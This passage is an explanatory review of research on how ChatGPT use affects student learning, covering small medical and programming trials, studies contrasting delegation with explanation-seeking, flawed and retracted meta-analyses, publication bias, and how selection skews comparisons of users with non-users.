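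Medical and dental schools have run small trials over longer periods. In *Integrating ChatGPT in Orthopedic Education for Medical Undergraduates* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), one group of third-year students in China revised orthopedics for a week with ChatGPT, while another used the rest of the internet. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT’s Real-Life Implementation in Undergraduate Dental Education* (Kavadella, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024), students in Cyprus had a month to prepare group presentations on radiation safety, some using ChatGPT and others a literature search.

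Researchers have also tested ChatGPT in the teaching of practical skills. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Application Capability of ChatGPT as an Instructor in Skills Education*, added ChatGPT to a week of training videos for dental students in Wuhan. *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance* describes seven days of simulated dental work in which either ChatGPT or a teacher guided the students. Ba, Zhang and Yi (2024), in *Enhancing clinical skills in pediatric trainees*, compared two weeks of ChatGPT-assisted instruction with conventional teaching.

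| Trial | Data and model | Students tested | Comparison group had | Chatbot group vs. comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | Spring 2023, GPT-4 | 110 | Internet search | 141 vs. 131 correct out of 214 (0.40 SD) |
| Kavadella and colleagues | March 2023, mostly GPT-3.5 | 70 | Literature search | 7.5 vs. 6.9 out of 10 (0.52 SD) |
| Huang and colleagues | Published 2025, GPT-3.5 | 187 | The same videos | 0.67 SD higher |
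| *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance* | Published October 2026, ChatGPT | 123 | A teacher | 77 vs. 67 points (about 0.7 SD) |
| Ba and colleagues | Published 2024, ChatGPT | 77 | Bedside teaching | No clear difference (−0.07 SD) |

Four of the five trials favor ChatGPT, some with very large effects for education research. But small trials often produce large effects, and these trials have other problems. In the Cyprus trial, teachers advised the ChatGPT group to check the chatbot's answers against a textbook or an article and correct them. Students who did this went over the material twice, and they might have learned as much by checking another unreliable source. All seven students who missed the test were in the comparison group, but even if each had scored a perfect 10, that group would still have scored slightly lower than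 the ChatGPT group.

In the orthopedics trial, 19 of the 129 recruits dropped out. Gan and colleagues also give two different averages for the ChatGPT group, 141.2 and 138.5, and only the first matches the difference they report. They also collected the students' marks in five end-of-semester exams. The ChatGPT group scored about 4 points higher in surgery and in obstetrics and gynecology, but did not do reliably better in the other three subjects or in total. Better results in two of five exams are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of a benefit.

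The null result is also weak evidence. According to Contractor and Reyes, who converted the figures to standard deviations, both groups of pediatric trainees scored close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a benefit to show.

Apart from the presentations in Cyprus, these trials gave students little work that ChatGPT could have done for them. A chatbot can't practice drilling a tooth for a student, and a student revising for a test has no essay to hand in. The trials therefore support the claim that ChatGPT can tutor, but they leave out the temptation to have it do the work, which is what worries people.

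This may also help explain why the Turkish experiment had the opposite result. Students there were supposed to learn by solving practice problems, which the chatbot would solve for them, and the exam tested the same kind of problem. At Middlebury, the chatbot could do the writing for students, but the test covered facts and concepts they could learn by reading and asking questions. An ordinary chatbot might well help students learn facts and concepts but harm learning that depends on solving problems. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the students' ages and how often the chatbot was wrong.

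### A larger experiment on assisted work

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (August 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. That is about five times as many as at Middlebury, and at first sight the results are even better. The students had to recommend ways to market the university's merchandise store. Some class periods got GPT-4o, some got a short training exercise in causal reasoning, some got both and some got neither. Trained graders marked the recommendations on a five-point scale, and students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher. Their answers contained more ideas, followed a clearer logic and looked more like experts' recommendations.

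But the graders marked only assisted work, and the students took no unassisted test, so the marks may not reflect what they learned. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT do the writing handed in much better first essays, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's.

OpenAI says that the Bocconi students weren't simply handing over their assignments, because they had to decide what to ask and what to keep. It also concedes that when AI can help produce expert-looking work, it's harder to tell from the final answer what a student understands. Students who did the training exercise came up with a wider range of ideas and explained better why those ideas might work, but their marks didn't rise, which also suggests that marks can miss improvements in students' work.

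### Selective students and fixed study time

The Middlebury students weren't typical. They averaged 1386 out of 1600 on the SAT, had an average GPA of 3.68 out of 4, and had volunteered for what the recruiters called "a study on learning." They may be more inclined than most students to ask for an explanation rather than an essay. In Berlin, the estimated gain from the tutor was, if anything, larger among students who had done poorly on an earlier test, which is some evidence that weaker students can benefit too.

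Among the Berlin students, those who said they didn't much mind being bored during the experiment gained 0.50 SD from the tutor, while those who minded more gained almost nothing. Fischer and colleagues warn that such subgroup comparisons are only suggestive because the groups are small. If the pattern is real, the tutor helps students who would have kept working anyway.

The more serious limit is that both experiments set a fixed period for the work. In Berlin, nobody could finish early. At Middlebury, students could stop before the 35 minutes were up, but they then had to sit in a virtual waiting room, and most used the full period. Students working at home can stop whenever they want. Contractor and Reyes say they don't take their findings to mean that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall, because many students probably use it to save time.

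Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much less time a student using ChatGPT could study and still learn as much as the comparison group. The comparison group gained about 26 points during the session, and students who used ChatGPT gained about 36. If learning rises in proportion to time, a ChatGPT user could gain 26 points in 26/36 of the session, or about 28 percent less time.

In the two experiments where students controlled their own time, they cut it by more than 28 percent. Barcaui's ChatGPT users in Brazil reported studying 45 percent less than the comparison group, and Bergh and Vassar's programmers in Sydney finished in two thirds of the time. Both groups then scored lower on unassisted tests. The 28 percent limit is probably too strict, because students usually learn less in the last ten minutes of a study session than in the first ten, so they could cut somewhat more before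 falling behind. It also doesn't account for students using the time they save to study something else.

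## The case that the way students use it decides the result

Some researchers think the way students use a chatbot is enough to explain the opposite results from Turkey and Middlebury. In their view, students learn less when they delegate work to it and more when they ask it for explanations. An experiment that reports one average for everyone with access combines both effects, so the result can be positive, zero or negative depending on how many students did each.

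Suppose that delegating costs a student 10 exam points, as it cost Maya, and that seeking explanations gains her 5. In one class, 70 percent of students seek explanations, 20 percent delegate, and the rest never open the chatbot. In another class, 40 percent seek explanations, 50 percent delegate, and again a tenth abstain. The average effect of access is then:

- first class: 0.70 × 5 + 0.20 × (−10) = +1.5 points
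- second class: 0.40 × 5 + 0.50 × (−10) = −3 points

A researcher studying the first class would report that ChatGPT helps students, while one studying the second would report that it harms them, and both would be right about the class they studied. In a third class, with exactly twice as many students asking for explanations as delegating their work, the average effect would be zero, even though access to ChatGPT had changed nearly every student's score.

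The two experiments roughly fit this pattern. In Turkey, students mostly used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, and exam scores fell. At Middlebury, most users asked for explanations, and scores rose. But one could explain almost any pair of average results by assuming the right mix of the two uses and the right effect for each. Supporting this view requires evidence that the two kinds of use have different effects when students are learning the same material.

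### Copied code in two Dutch courses

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) distinguish between using a chatbot to replace one's own work, which is delegation, and using it to support that work, which is explanation-seeking. They first looked for delegation in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. The 113 students had regular Python homework that counted toward their grades.

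Because the researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, they gave GPT-3.5 each homework question fifty times and measured how closely a student's code matched the nearest of the fifty answers, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). They then followed each student from question to question. On a grading scale where full marks were 1, an exact match was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on that question and 0.02 lower on every later question.

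Students may have turned to ChatGPT when the course was getting too hard for them, which would produce the same pattern. To account for this, Lehmann and colleagues used ChatGPT's outages, which students could not have predicted. Students working during an outage handed in code that looked less like ChatGPT's. Using only the differences in copying that the outages caused, they estimate that an exact match with ChatGPT's code lowered the grade on every later question by 0.06.

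That larger figure is hard to take literally. The average match was 0.42, so a student who copies ten solutions outright adds about 10 × (1 − 0.42) = 5.8 to her running total of similarity. At 0.06 per unit, she would lose 0.35 on every later question, in courses where the average grade was 0.95. At 0.02, she would lose about 0.12, which is easier to believe. The later questions were also homework, done with ChatGPT available, so neither figure comes from an unassisted test. Because only delegation leaves a trace in the code, the field data can't show what happened to students who asked for explanations.

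### An accidental block on copy and paste

To observe both kinds of use, Lehmann and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment at a German university. In June 2024 they gave 107 students, nearly all of them new to Python, 45 minutes to work through 24 short units, each with an explanation, an example and a practice question. A randomly chosen group had GPT-3.5, which could solve all the exercises, in a window beside them. All the students took a 20-question test without GPT-3.5 before and after the session, and earned a euro for each correct answer on the second test.

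During the experiment, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's software was blocking copy and paste. Students who wanted ChatGPT to solve an exercise had to type it in and then retype the answer, and some made mistakes. Three weeks later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 69 students from the same pool, this time with copy and paste working.

They sorted the messages by what students wanted. One message asking for a solution began "complete the function hypotenuse", and one asking for an explanation was "explain what the str() function does".

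| | Pasting blocked | Pasting allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per student with access | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Messages asking for a solution | 42 percent | 64 percent |
| Messages asking for an explanation | 31 percent | 18 percent |
| Practice questions solved, with vs. without access | 16.3 vs. 15.1 | 18.0 vs. 14.3 |
| Improvement between tests, with vs. without access | 5.4 vs. 4.8 questions | 5.0 vs. 4.2 questions |

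Access had no reliable effect on the final test in either round. Students who could paste did, though, each ask for about three more solutions than those who could not, but no more explanations. In the second round, students made 42 percent of their requests for a solution before attempting the exercise.

Lehmann and colleagues divide learning into how many topics a student covers and how well she understands each one. Among students with the chatbot, they estimate that being able to paste added 1.73 practice questions. When they compare students who had solved the same number of practice questions, those who could paste got 1.41 fewer answers right on the final test. Each extra practice question went with 0.67 more correct answers, so the two effects almost cancel:

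net effect = 1.73 × 0.67 − 1.41 ≈ −0.25 questions out of 20

If this account is right, delegating work to ChatGPT should do more harm in ordinary homework than it did in the laboratory. A student who has time to finish every exercise at home doesn't cover more topics by copying answers, but she still understands each topic less well.

A simpler explanation, though, is that a practice question counted as solved even when ChatGPT had solved it. A student who solved twelve exercises and copied six from ChatGPT has the same count as one who solved all eighteen, but she would probably do worse on the test. Her lower "understanding" might mean only that she learned little from the six she copied. That doesn't show she would have finished those six without the chatbot in the time she had.

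The link between asking for explanations and test scores is weaker than this view implies. Among students who had got equally far, each request for an explanation was associated with about 0.25 more correct answers on the final test. Without adjusting for progress, there was no association, possibly because asking took time that students could have spent on the next unit. Each request for a solution was associated with about 0.2 fewer correct answers overall, but this association was slightly too weak to rule out chance.

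The accident is useful as evidence because the students didn't choose it. Those in the second round delegated more because pasting worked, presumably not because they were lazier. The researchers did not assign students to the two rounds at random, but the groups without a chatbot did about equally well in both. The comparison is therefore close to a real experiment on delegation, and the extra delegation did no measurable harm. But the comparison was small, and the margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.7 questions to a gain of about 1.2.

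The effect of access also depended on what students already knew. Access raised the final score by about 2.5 questions more for students who had done well on the first test than for the others, who gained almost nothing. An explanation may help a student more if they already know enough to follow it. The example of the two classes left this out by assuming that each kind of use had the same effect in both. If the effect varies with students' knowledge, knowing the mix of uses in a class wouldn't be enough to predict the average.

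Lehmann and colleagues suspect that students delegate work to the chatbot mainly for lack of self-control, since learning takes effort now but the benefits come later. Students with the chatbot also rated their progress higher than their test results justified.

### What the Middlebury students asked for

The Middlebury experiment allows a more direct comparison, because Contractor and Reyes kept the logs of students' conversations with ChatGPT. For one essay, students had to analyze the three main barriers to scaling up carbon capture and decide which matters most. Three invented students show how conversations about it can differ. The first pastes in the assignment, asks for 500 words, then asks for a less formal version and hands that in. The second asks why capturing carbon from the open air costs more than at a power plant and what a higher carbon price would change, then writes the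 essay herself. The third asks the same questions but has ChatGPT turn her notes into paragraphs.

A research assistant read the real conversations and classified them by this distinction. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61 percent only sought explanations or other help with their own work, 9 percent only delegated, and 27 percent did both. The rest had off-topic conversations. A detector flagged as AI-written 86 percent of the text from students who only delegated, 57 percent from those who did both, and 21 percent from those who only sought help.

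The table shows how far each group stood above or below the students without access, in SDs.

| | Explanations only | Both | Delegation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 46 | 20 | 7 |
| First essay, AI allowed | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
| Essay a week later, no AI | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |
| Test right after the session | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Test a week later | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |

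The delegators' essays fell from 1.50 SD above the comparison group to 0.14 SD below it. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but most of it can be explained without any effect on learning, because ChatGPT had written much of the first essay and none of the second.

The evidence on whether delegators ended up knowing less than the other students is weak. There were only seven delegators, and the margin of error for their result on the later test runs from about −1.0 to +0.5 SD, which includes the explanation-seekers' +0.24. Sorting the students also required judgment. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model label the same conversations, its labels matched the assistant's 87 percent of the time for whether a conversation included delegation and 82 percent for explanation-seeking. In a group of seven, reclassifying one or two students could change the result noticeably.

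The students who both asked ChatGPT for explanations and had it write for them don't fit the simplest version of this view well. They delegated much of their writing, but did at least as well as the pure explanation-seekers on both tests and on the unaided essay. They also read and searched for about as long as the explanation-seekers, while the pure delegators spent about a third less time on it. Perhaps having ChatGPT write a paragraph does little harm to a student who has done the reading, and the delegators did worse because they did less of it. This is only a guess, because the groups were so small.

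### A Finnish exam that allowed AI

Researchers at the University of Eastern Finland compared the ways students used AI in an exam for an introductory course in qualitative research methods. Students could use AI if they disclosed it. According to InternetUA's *ШІ може погіршити ваші результати на іспиті* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, 159 of the 891 students disclosed using AI, and about 85 percent of those used ChatGPT. The report does not give the date of the exam or the version of the chatbot.

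The most common approach was to take the AI's answer and edit it lightly. Other students asked for ideas and wrote the answer themselves. The fewest wrote an answer first and then asked the AI what was missing. On a six-point task analyzing a small dataset, students who lightly edited the AI's answer averaged 3.8, those who disclosed no AI use averaged 4.6, and those who wrote first and then asked for comments averaged 5.5. On a three-point definition question, the same groups averaged 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5. They ranked in the same order on the third task, evaluating a research design.

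Students had the chatbot during the exam, so these marks are for assisted work and don't show what anyone had learned. They do show that delegation doesn't always produce better work, even while the chatbot is available. The researchers attributed much of the gap to the marking scheme, which rewarded use of the course materials, while the AI's definitions were smooth but generic. At Middlebury, where graders scored more general qualities such as organization and clarity, students who delegated got the highest marks. A student in Finland might have closed the gap by giving a current model the course readings along with the question.

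AI users as a whole scored higher than non-users, even though delegation was the most common approach and delegators scored lowest. For both to hold on the data analysis task, delegators can't have been much more than half of the users. Even if all the other users had averaged 5.5, the users' overall average would stay above 4.6 only if the delegators' share was below:

(5.5 − 4.6) ÷ (5.5 − 3.8) ≈ 53 percent

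As in the example of the two classes, the average was favorable even though a large group did worse than non-users. The comparison with non-users is doubtful, however, because some of them may have used AI without disclosing it. Only 18 percent of the Finnish students disclosed any AI use, whereas nearly all the UK undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey had used it for assessed work.

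In a study from NTNU, a Norwegian university, the students who didn't use AI did best in the exam, the reverse of the overall result in Finland. Forskning.no's *Studenter som ikke brukte KI, presterte best på eksamen* (2026) adds that grades varied with both how much students used AI and how they used it. The two results could differ because the students used AI differently, or because different kinds of students chose not to use it.

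### The use or the student

Students chose how to use the chatbot in all of these comparisons except the accident with copy and paste. A diligent student is more likely to write a draft before asking for comments, and she would probably have scored well without them.

The Finnish researchers similarly interpret their results through self-regulated learning, the habit of planning, checking and correcting one's own work. They suggest that students who already have this habit carry it over to AI. If so, part of the gap between 3.8 and 5.5 existed before anyone opened ChatGPT, and a delegator who adopted the other students' method would not necessarily get their marks.

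Contractor and Reyes adjust for students' grades, prior knowledge of the topic and much else, and they call their comparison descriptive. The adjustment helps because the groups differed. Five of the seven delegators were men, compared with about a quarter of the explanation-seekers. But the adjustment can't fully capture how much students cared about learning the material, which determines whether they delegate in Contractor and Reyes's own model. If that model is right, the delegators would probably have learned less than their classmates even without a chatbot.

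In the first round at the German laboratory, six students who had access to ChatGPT never used it. They improved by 7.8 questions on average, while students without access improved by 4.8. ChatGPT can't have taught these six any Python, so the extra three questions must come from chance or from the kind of student who chooses not to use an available chatbot. That difference is larger than nearly every effect that Lehmann and colleagues report for the chatbot itself.

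Experiments that steer randomly chosen students toward one kind of use provide better evidence. In four of the six that Contractor and Reyes collected, steering students away from delegation raised later test scores. Two other comparisons, based on what students chose to do, also support the view. People who asked for hints outscored those who asked for answers, and among Chinese secondary students the losses were concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest. Both comparisons have the same weakness as the Finnish results, because people who rush their homework may do badly in exams with or without a chatbot.

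Even if the way students use ChatGPT decides the result, a teacher who allows it can't control how each student uses it. She has to guess how they will use it, and that can change. In a study in Germany, disabling copy and paste sharply cut requests for solutions. In a study in Turkey, where nothing discouraged students from asking the ordinary chatbot for the answer, they did so more often in the last session than in the first.

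## The case that the evidence is too weak for a verdict

Skeptics think it is too early to argue over these explanations, because most studies can't show whether ChatGPT changed what students learned. They think nobody should advise schools either way until better experiments exist, though they don't claim that ChatGPT has no effect.

Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, set three minimum conditions for an interpretable result. Researchers must specify exactly what students did with ChatGPT, specify what the comparison group did instead, and use a test that measures learning. Suppose one class gets ChatGPT and weekly feedback on drafts, while another gets ordinary lectures. If the first class writes better essays, either ChatGPT or the feedback could be the reason. Weidlich and colleagues checked some of the experiments behind a 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and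 colleagues, and only a small minority met all three conditions. They conclude that average effects from such meta-analyses could be too low as well as too high.

*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) then examined all 62 studies in that meta-analysis, which had reported an average gain of 0.70 SD. The studies contained 63 comparisons between a group that used ChatGPT and a group that didn't. Lawson and colleagues looked for three things that should be the same in both groups.

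| | Same | Different | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods | 11 | 19 | 33 |
| Practice with tasks like those on the test* | 14 | 6 | 28 |
| Study time | 21 | 4 | 38 |

*Only for the 48 comparisons that measured learning directly.

When the teaching methods differed, the difference favored the ChatGPT group in 18 of 19 cases. Only six comparisons clearly matched on everything.

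Fourteen of the 63 comparisons didn't measure learning directly and often relied on students' opinions of their own progress. One more didn't give enough information to tell whether it measured learning. In seven others, the ChatGPT group could use the chatbot on the final test. In one of these, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the comparison group translated it by hand. The number of comparisons that allowed ChatGPT on the test may be higher, because many studies don't report whether they did.

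That left 41 comparisons. The ChatGPT group did better in 27, worse in two, and about the same in nine. The other three had mixed or unusable results. But only two of the 38 comparisons with a clear result had groups that definitely matched, and they split, with one favoring ChatGPT and the other the comparison group.

Much of this is a problem of poor reporting, not proven bias. If one assumes that every missing detail was fine, 43 of the 63 comparisons pass. Whether a mismatch matters also depends on the question. Lawson and colleagues object when students with ChatGPT can look things up while the others get no help, because any source of help might have produced the gain. A teacher choosing between ChatGPT and no help doesn't need to separate ChatGPT's effect from the effect of having any help, but she does need to know if the ChatGPT group also had extra teaching, because her students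 won't get that from ChatGPT alone.

### A popular result and its retraction

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 81st percentile. They recommended using ChatGPT widely at all grade levels. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), readers opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month. Other researchers eventually cited it more than 500 times.

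Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway soon found errors in Wang and Fan's paper. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, they described mistakes in the data taken from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and problems with the analysis. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic asked the journal to consider retracting the paper after two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had resolved nothing.

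Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* lists more of their objections. Wang and Fan gave inconsistent figures for the number of studies, weighted the studies wrongly and mislabeled several of them. They also included a retracted study and others that were too small or reported implausibly large gains. Their own chart of the results pointed to an average of about 0.5, not 0.867.

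Lawson and colleagues found similar problems among the 20 studies that weren't also in Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis. One duplicated another study, one had been retracted, one didn't compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and one was itself a meta-analysis.

The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, almost a year after publishing it. According to the retraction notice, "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" undermined the editor's confidence in the conclusions, and Wang and Fan had not responded to correspondence about the retraction.

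Of the 51 studies in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis, 31 also appear in Deng and colleagues', so the two averages were bound to be similar. The gain of 0.70 SD that Deng and colleagues found is therefore weak confirmation of Wang and Fan's result. Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher who criticized both meta-analyses, reported that Wang and Fan had also copied the earlier team's search terms, including the spelling mistakes. The retraction doesn't show that ChatGPT is useless, and it doesn't weaken the better studies among the 51.

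### How researchers average studies that disagree

An average can mislead even when researchers calculate it correctly. Most meta-analyses in this field use a *random-effects* average, which allows for the true effect of a chatbot to differ from one study to another. Each study gets this weight:

weight = 1 / (standard error² + variance between studies)

A study's standard error measures how much its result could vary by chance, and it shrinks as the number of students grows. The variance between studies measures how much their true effects differ.

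Take two invented studies. The first has 1,600 students, a gain of 0.10 SD and a standard error of 0.05. The second has only 64 students, a gain of 0.80 SD and a standard error of 0.25. If the true effect were the same everywhere, the variance between studies would be zero:

- large study: 1 / 0.05² = 400
- small study: 1 / 0.25² = 16

The large study would get 96 percent of the weight, and the average gain would be 0.13 SD. Now suppose that the variance between studies is 0.25:

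- large study: 1 / (0.0025 + 0.25) ≈ 3.96
- small study: 1 / (0.0625 + 0.25) = 3.20

The large study now gets only 55 percent of the weight, even though it has 25 times as many students as the small one. The average triples to 0.41 SD.

A variance of 0.25 is realistic. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) estimated that value for programming students. It covered ten studies, published from 2023 to 2025, with a total of 1,069 participants. Most of the studies used OpenAI's models. The average gain was 0.14 SD, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.47. In three studies, students with AI could also use it in the exam, and this made a significant difference to the results.

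Weighting studies more evenly makes sense if chatbots affect different classes differently, because even an enormous study of one class then provides little evidence about the others. But this only works if the published studies are a fair sample. If small studies get published mainly when they find large gains, more even weighting gives more influence to the results that researchers should trust least.

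### Publication bias

*Publication bias* is the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than those with disappointing ones. Suppose ChatGPT makes no difference, and twenty teachers each test it on a small class. By chance, a few will see large gains. If only those few publish, a meta-analysis will show a large benefit that doesn't exist. To detect this bias, researchers check whether small studies report suspiciously large gains and few report losses. They can then estimate what the average would be without the bias.

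*Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalyzed Wang and Fan's data and found no evidence of a benefit after correcting for publication bias. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and coauthors, collected 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, including work from before 2023. Its corrected average effect is 0.196 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323, and is about a third of the uncorrected average.

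That interval describes the uncertainty about the average. Bartoš and coauthors also give a *prediction interval*, the range where a new study's effect would probably fall, which runs from −1.521 to 1.908 SD. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten new studies would find a loss. Some of this spread probably comes from badly run studies rather than real differences between classrooms, but the average is still little help in predicting the effect in any one classroom.

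In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, an essay for Code Acts in Education, Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh reports that Patrick O'Neill also examined a sample of these meta-analyses and concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims.

Some newer meta-analyses are more favorable. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) pooled 22 publications from November 2022 to December 2024 and found a moderate positive effect. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis on learning mathematics that is updated as new studies appear, found an average gain of 0.50 SD after correction for publication bias. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 0.00 to 0.72, but the test for publication bias gave weak evidence that there was none.

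Publication bias may be worse in some subjects than in others. But corrections for it deal only with missing studies. If students used ChatGPT during the test, their scores would inflate the average even if researchers had published every study.

### Twenty strong studies among 818

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in March 2026, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues reviewed a Stanford University collection of 818 papers on AI relevant to schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Fourteen of the 20 examined students' use of AI, none of them in an American school.

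Nearly half the papers described how people use AI, and nearly half dealt with technical matters such as building or testing software, so most of the 98 percent did not try to measure the effect of AI. A November 2026 update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. Of 868 new papers, 201 were randomized experiments or close substitutes, and 32 of those (about 16 percent) met the reviewers' standard. Some of the other 169 may have failed only because they were off topic.

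The update brought the total to 52 studies, 42 of them on students. In March, the experiments on general-purpose chatbots suggested that students who used them did worse when tested alone, but by November the reviewers had two American experiments that found the opposite. Tools designed for teaching had also looked more promising than ordinary chatbots in March, but some of the new experiments found no such advantage. Such large changes in eight months support the skeptics' advice to wait.

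A study can also meet the standard and still be small or contain errors. One of the new experiments compared ChatGPT with other online resources among 24 Canadian programming students. With 12 in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.8 SD either way, so even an effect as large as Wang and Fan's would be barely distinguishable from chance. The reviewers also rely on Barcaui's experiment in Brazil, despite the inconsistencies in its published figures.

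### A stricter average

Contractor and Reyes partly answer the skeptics. Their search found 14 randomized experiments, not counting their own, that had at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI and an unassisted test. These experiments gave 24 separate estimates, with an average gain of 0.19 SD (margin of error 0.08 to 0.29). That is almost twice the median effect of 0.10 SD in an earlier review of 747 education experiments.

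These rules exclude most of the studies that the critics complain about, but not every study in which ChatGPT or another tool came with new teaching. In the largest of the 14 trials, students in Sierra Leone used Google's Gemini in pairs during lessons that also included teacher-set goals and class discussions. Google's own team helped run that trial.

The individual estimates range from −0.19 SD, for the ordinary chatbot in Turkey, to 0.86 SD, for engineering students who followed a structured set of prompts. The pool combines very different tools:

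- ordinary ChatGPT, with and without guidance
- answer-withholding tutors in Turkey and Munich
- the textbook tutor in Berlin
- hints and feedback on physics homework in China
- Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, which children used to learn Python
- Microsoft Copilot in English classes in Nigeria
- Gemini's Guided Learning feature in Sierra Leone

Contractor and Reyes first combined the estimates within each study so that every study would count once. The Turkish experiment therefore enters their average at about −0.10 SD, roughly halfway between the loss with the ordinary chatbot and the near-zero result with the tutor. This roughly halves the loss, which is the most widely quoted evidence against ordinary chatbots.

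The margin of error also shows roughly how much the true effects differ. An interval from 0.08 to 0.29 implies a standard error of about 0.054. In a random-effects average, the squared standard error is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, and no study's weight can exceed 1 divided by the variance between studies. With 14 studies, that gives an upper limit:

variance between studies ≤ 14 × 0.054² ≈ 0.04

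The standard deviation of the true effects is then at most about 0.2, which would put the effect in a new study between −0.2 and 0.6 SD. That range is far narrower than the one Bartoš and coauthors found, so the results of better studies seem more consistent. But it still includes losses as large as the one in Turkey.

### What a teacher can take from the average

A teacher whose students use an ordinary chatbot would do better to look only at the experiments that tested something similar. Nine of the 14 studies did, although a few added some instruction. The table lists them from largest to smallest, and its student counts include any groups that used a different tool.

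| Setting | Data and model | Students | Effect on unassisted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics, Turkey | 2023, GPT-4 | 839 | −0.19 SD |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | Published 2026, ChatGPT | 572 | 0.04 SD |
| Java programming, Munich | Published 2026, ChatGPT | 275 | −0.01 SD |
| Dental skills, Wuhan | Published 2025, GPT-3.5 | 187 | 0.67 SD |
| Python, Germany (two rounds) | 2024, GPT-3.5 | 176 | 0.25 and 0.42 SD |
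| Orthopedics, China | 2023, GPT-4 | 110 | 0.40 SD |
| Construction engineering | Published 2026, AI assistant | 95 | 0.09 SD |
| Pediatrics, China | Published 2024, ChatGPT | 77 | −0.07 SD |
| Dental studies, Cyprus | 2023, mostly GPT-3.5 | 70 | 0.52 SD |

The three largest studies average −0.05 SD, while the six smaller ones average about 0.32 SD. Publication bias would produce this pattern, and Contractor and Reyes's average doesn't correct for it. But the difference could also come from how much work students could delegate, which was a lot in the three largest studies and usually little in the four medical and dental ones. Nine studies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

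On an exam with a standard deviation of 20 points, the overall average of 0.19 SD is a gain of about 4 points. This is reasonable evidence that giving students some form of AI while they study doesn't generally lower their later scores, but it is a poor forecast for a particular class, because the same figures are consistent with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 12. If the students in a class practice on problems that ChatGPT can solve and the exam has similar problems, the result from Turkey is probably a better guide than the average. If they mainly use ChatGPT to revise facts and concepts, the medical trials are a closer match, though they are small.

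Most of these experiments lasted between a single session and a few weeks, and students were often supervised. A teacher who allows ChatGPT for homework is deciding about a whole year of unsupervised work. Walker and colleagues found a few experiments that retested students within about a week, but none that showed whether gains last much longer.

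## Why comparing users with non-users can mislead

To learn about ordinary use over longer periods, researchers and journalists often compare students who already use ChatGPT with students who don't. These comparisons are inexpensive and can cover whole countries, but they are subject to *selection*, meaning that users and non-users may have differed before any of them used a chatbot. A gap in their scores may therefore reflect those earlier differences as well as the chatbot's effect.

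Selection can make a helpful tool look harmful. Suppose a course has 100 strong students, who would score 80 on the final exam without ChatGPT, and 100 weak ones, who would score 60. Using ChatGPT adds 2 points to anyone's score. The weak students feel they need the help, so 80 of them use it, along with only 20 of the strong ones. The averages are then:

- users: (20 × 82 + 80 × 62) ÷ 100 = 66
- non-users: (80 × 80 + 20 × 60) ÷ 100 = 76

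ChatGPT helped everyone who used it, but it appears to have cost them 10 points. Now suppose that it lowers scores by 2 points, and that 80 of the strong students use it but only 20 of the weak ones:

- users: (80 × 78 + 20 × 58) ÷ 100 = 74
- non-users: (20 × 80 + 80 × 60) ÷ 100 = 64

This time a harmful tool appears to add 10 points. In both courses, the gap has two parts:

gap between users and non-users = effect of the chatbot + gap that would have existed anyway

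That is 2 − 12 = −10 in the first course and −2 + 12 = 10 in the second. A researcher who has only the exam scores can see each total but not the two numbers that make it up. Having 200,000 students instead of 200 wouldn't help, because the averages would be the same and the researcher would only be more confident in the wrong answer.

### The PISA results of September 2026

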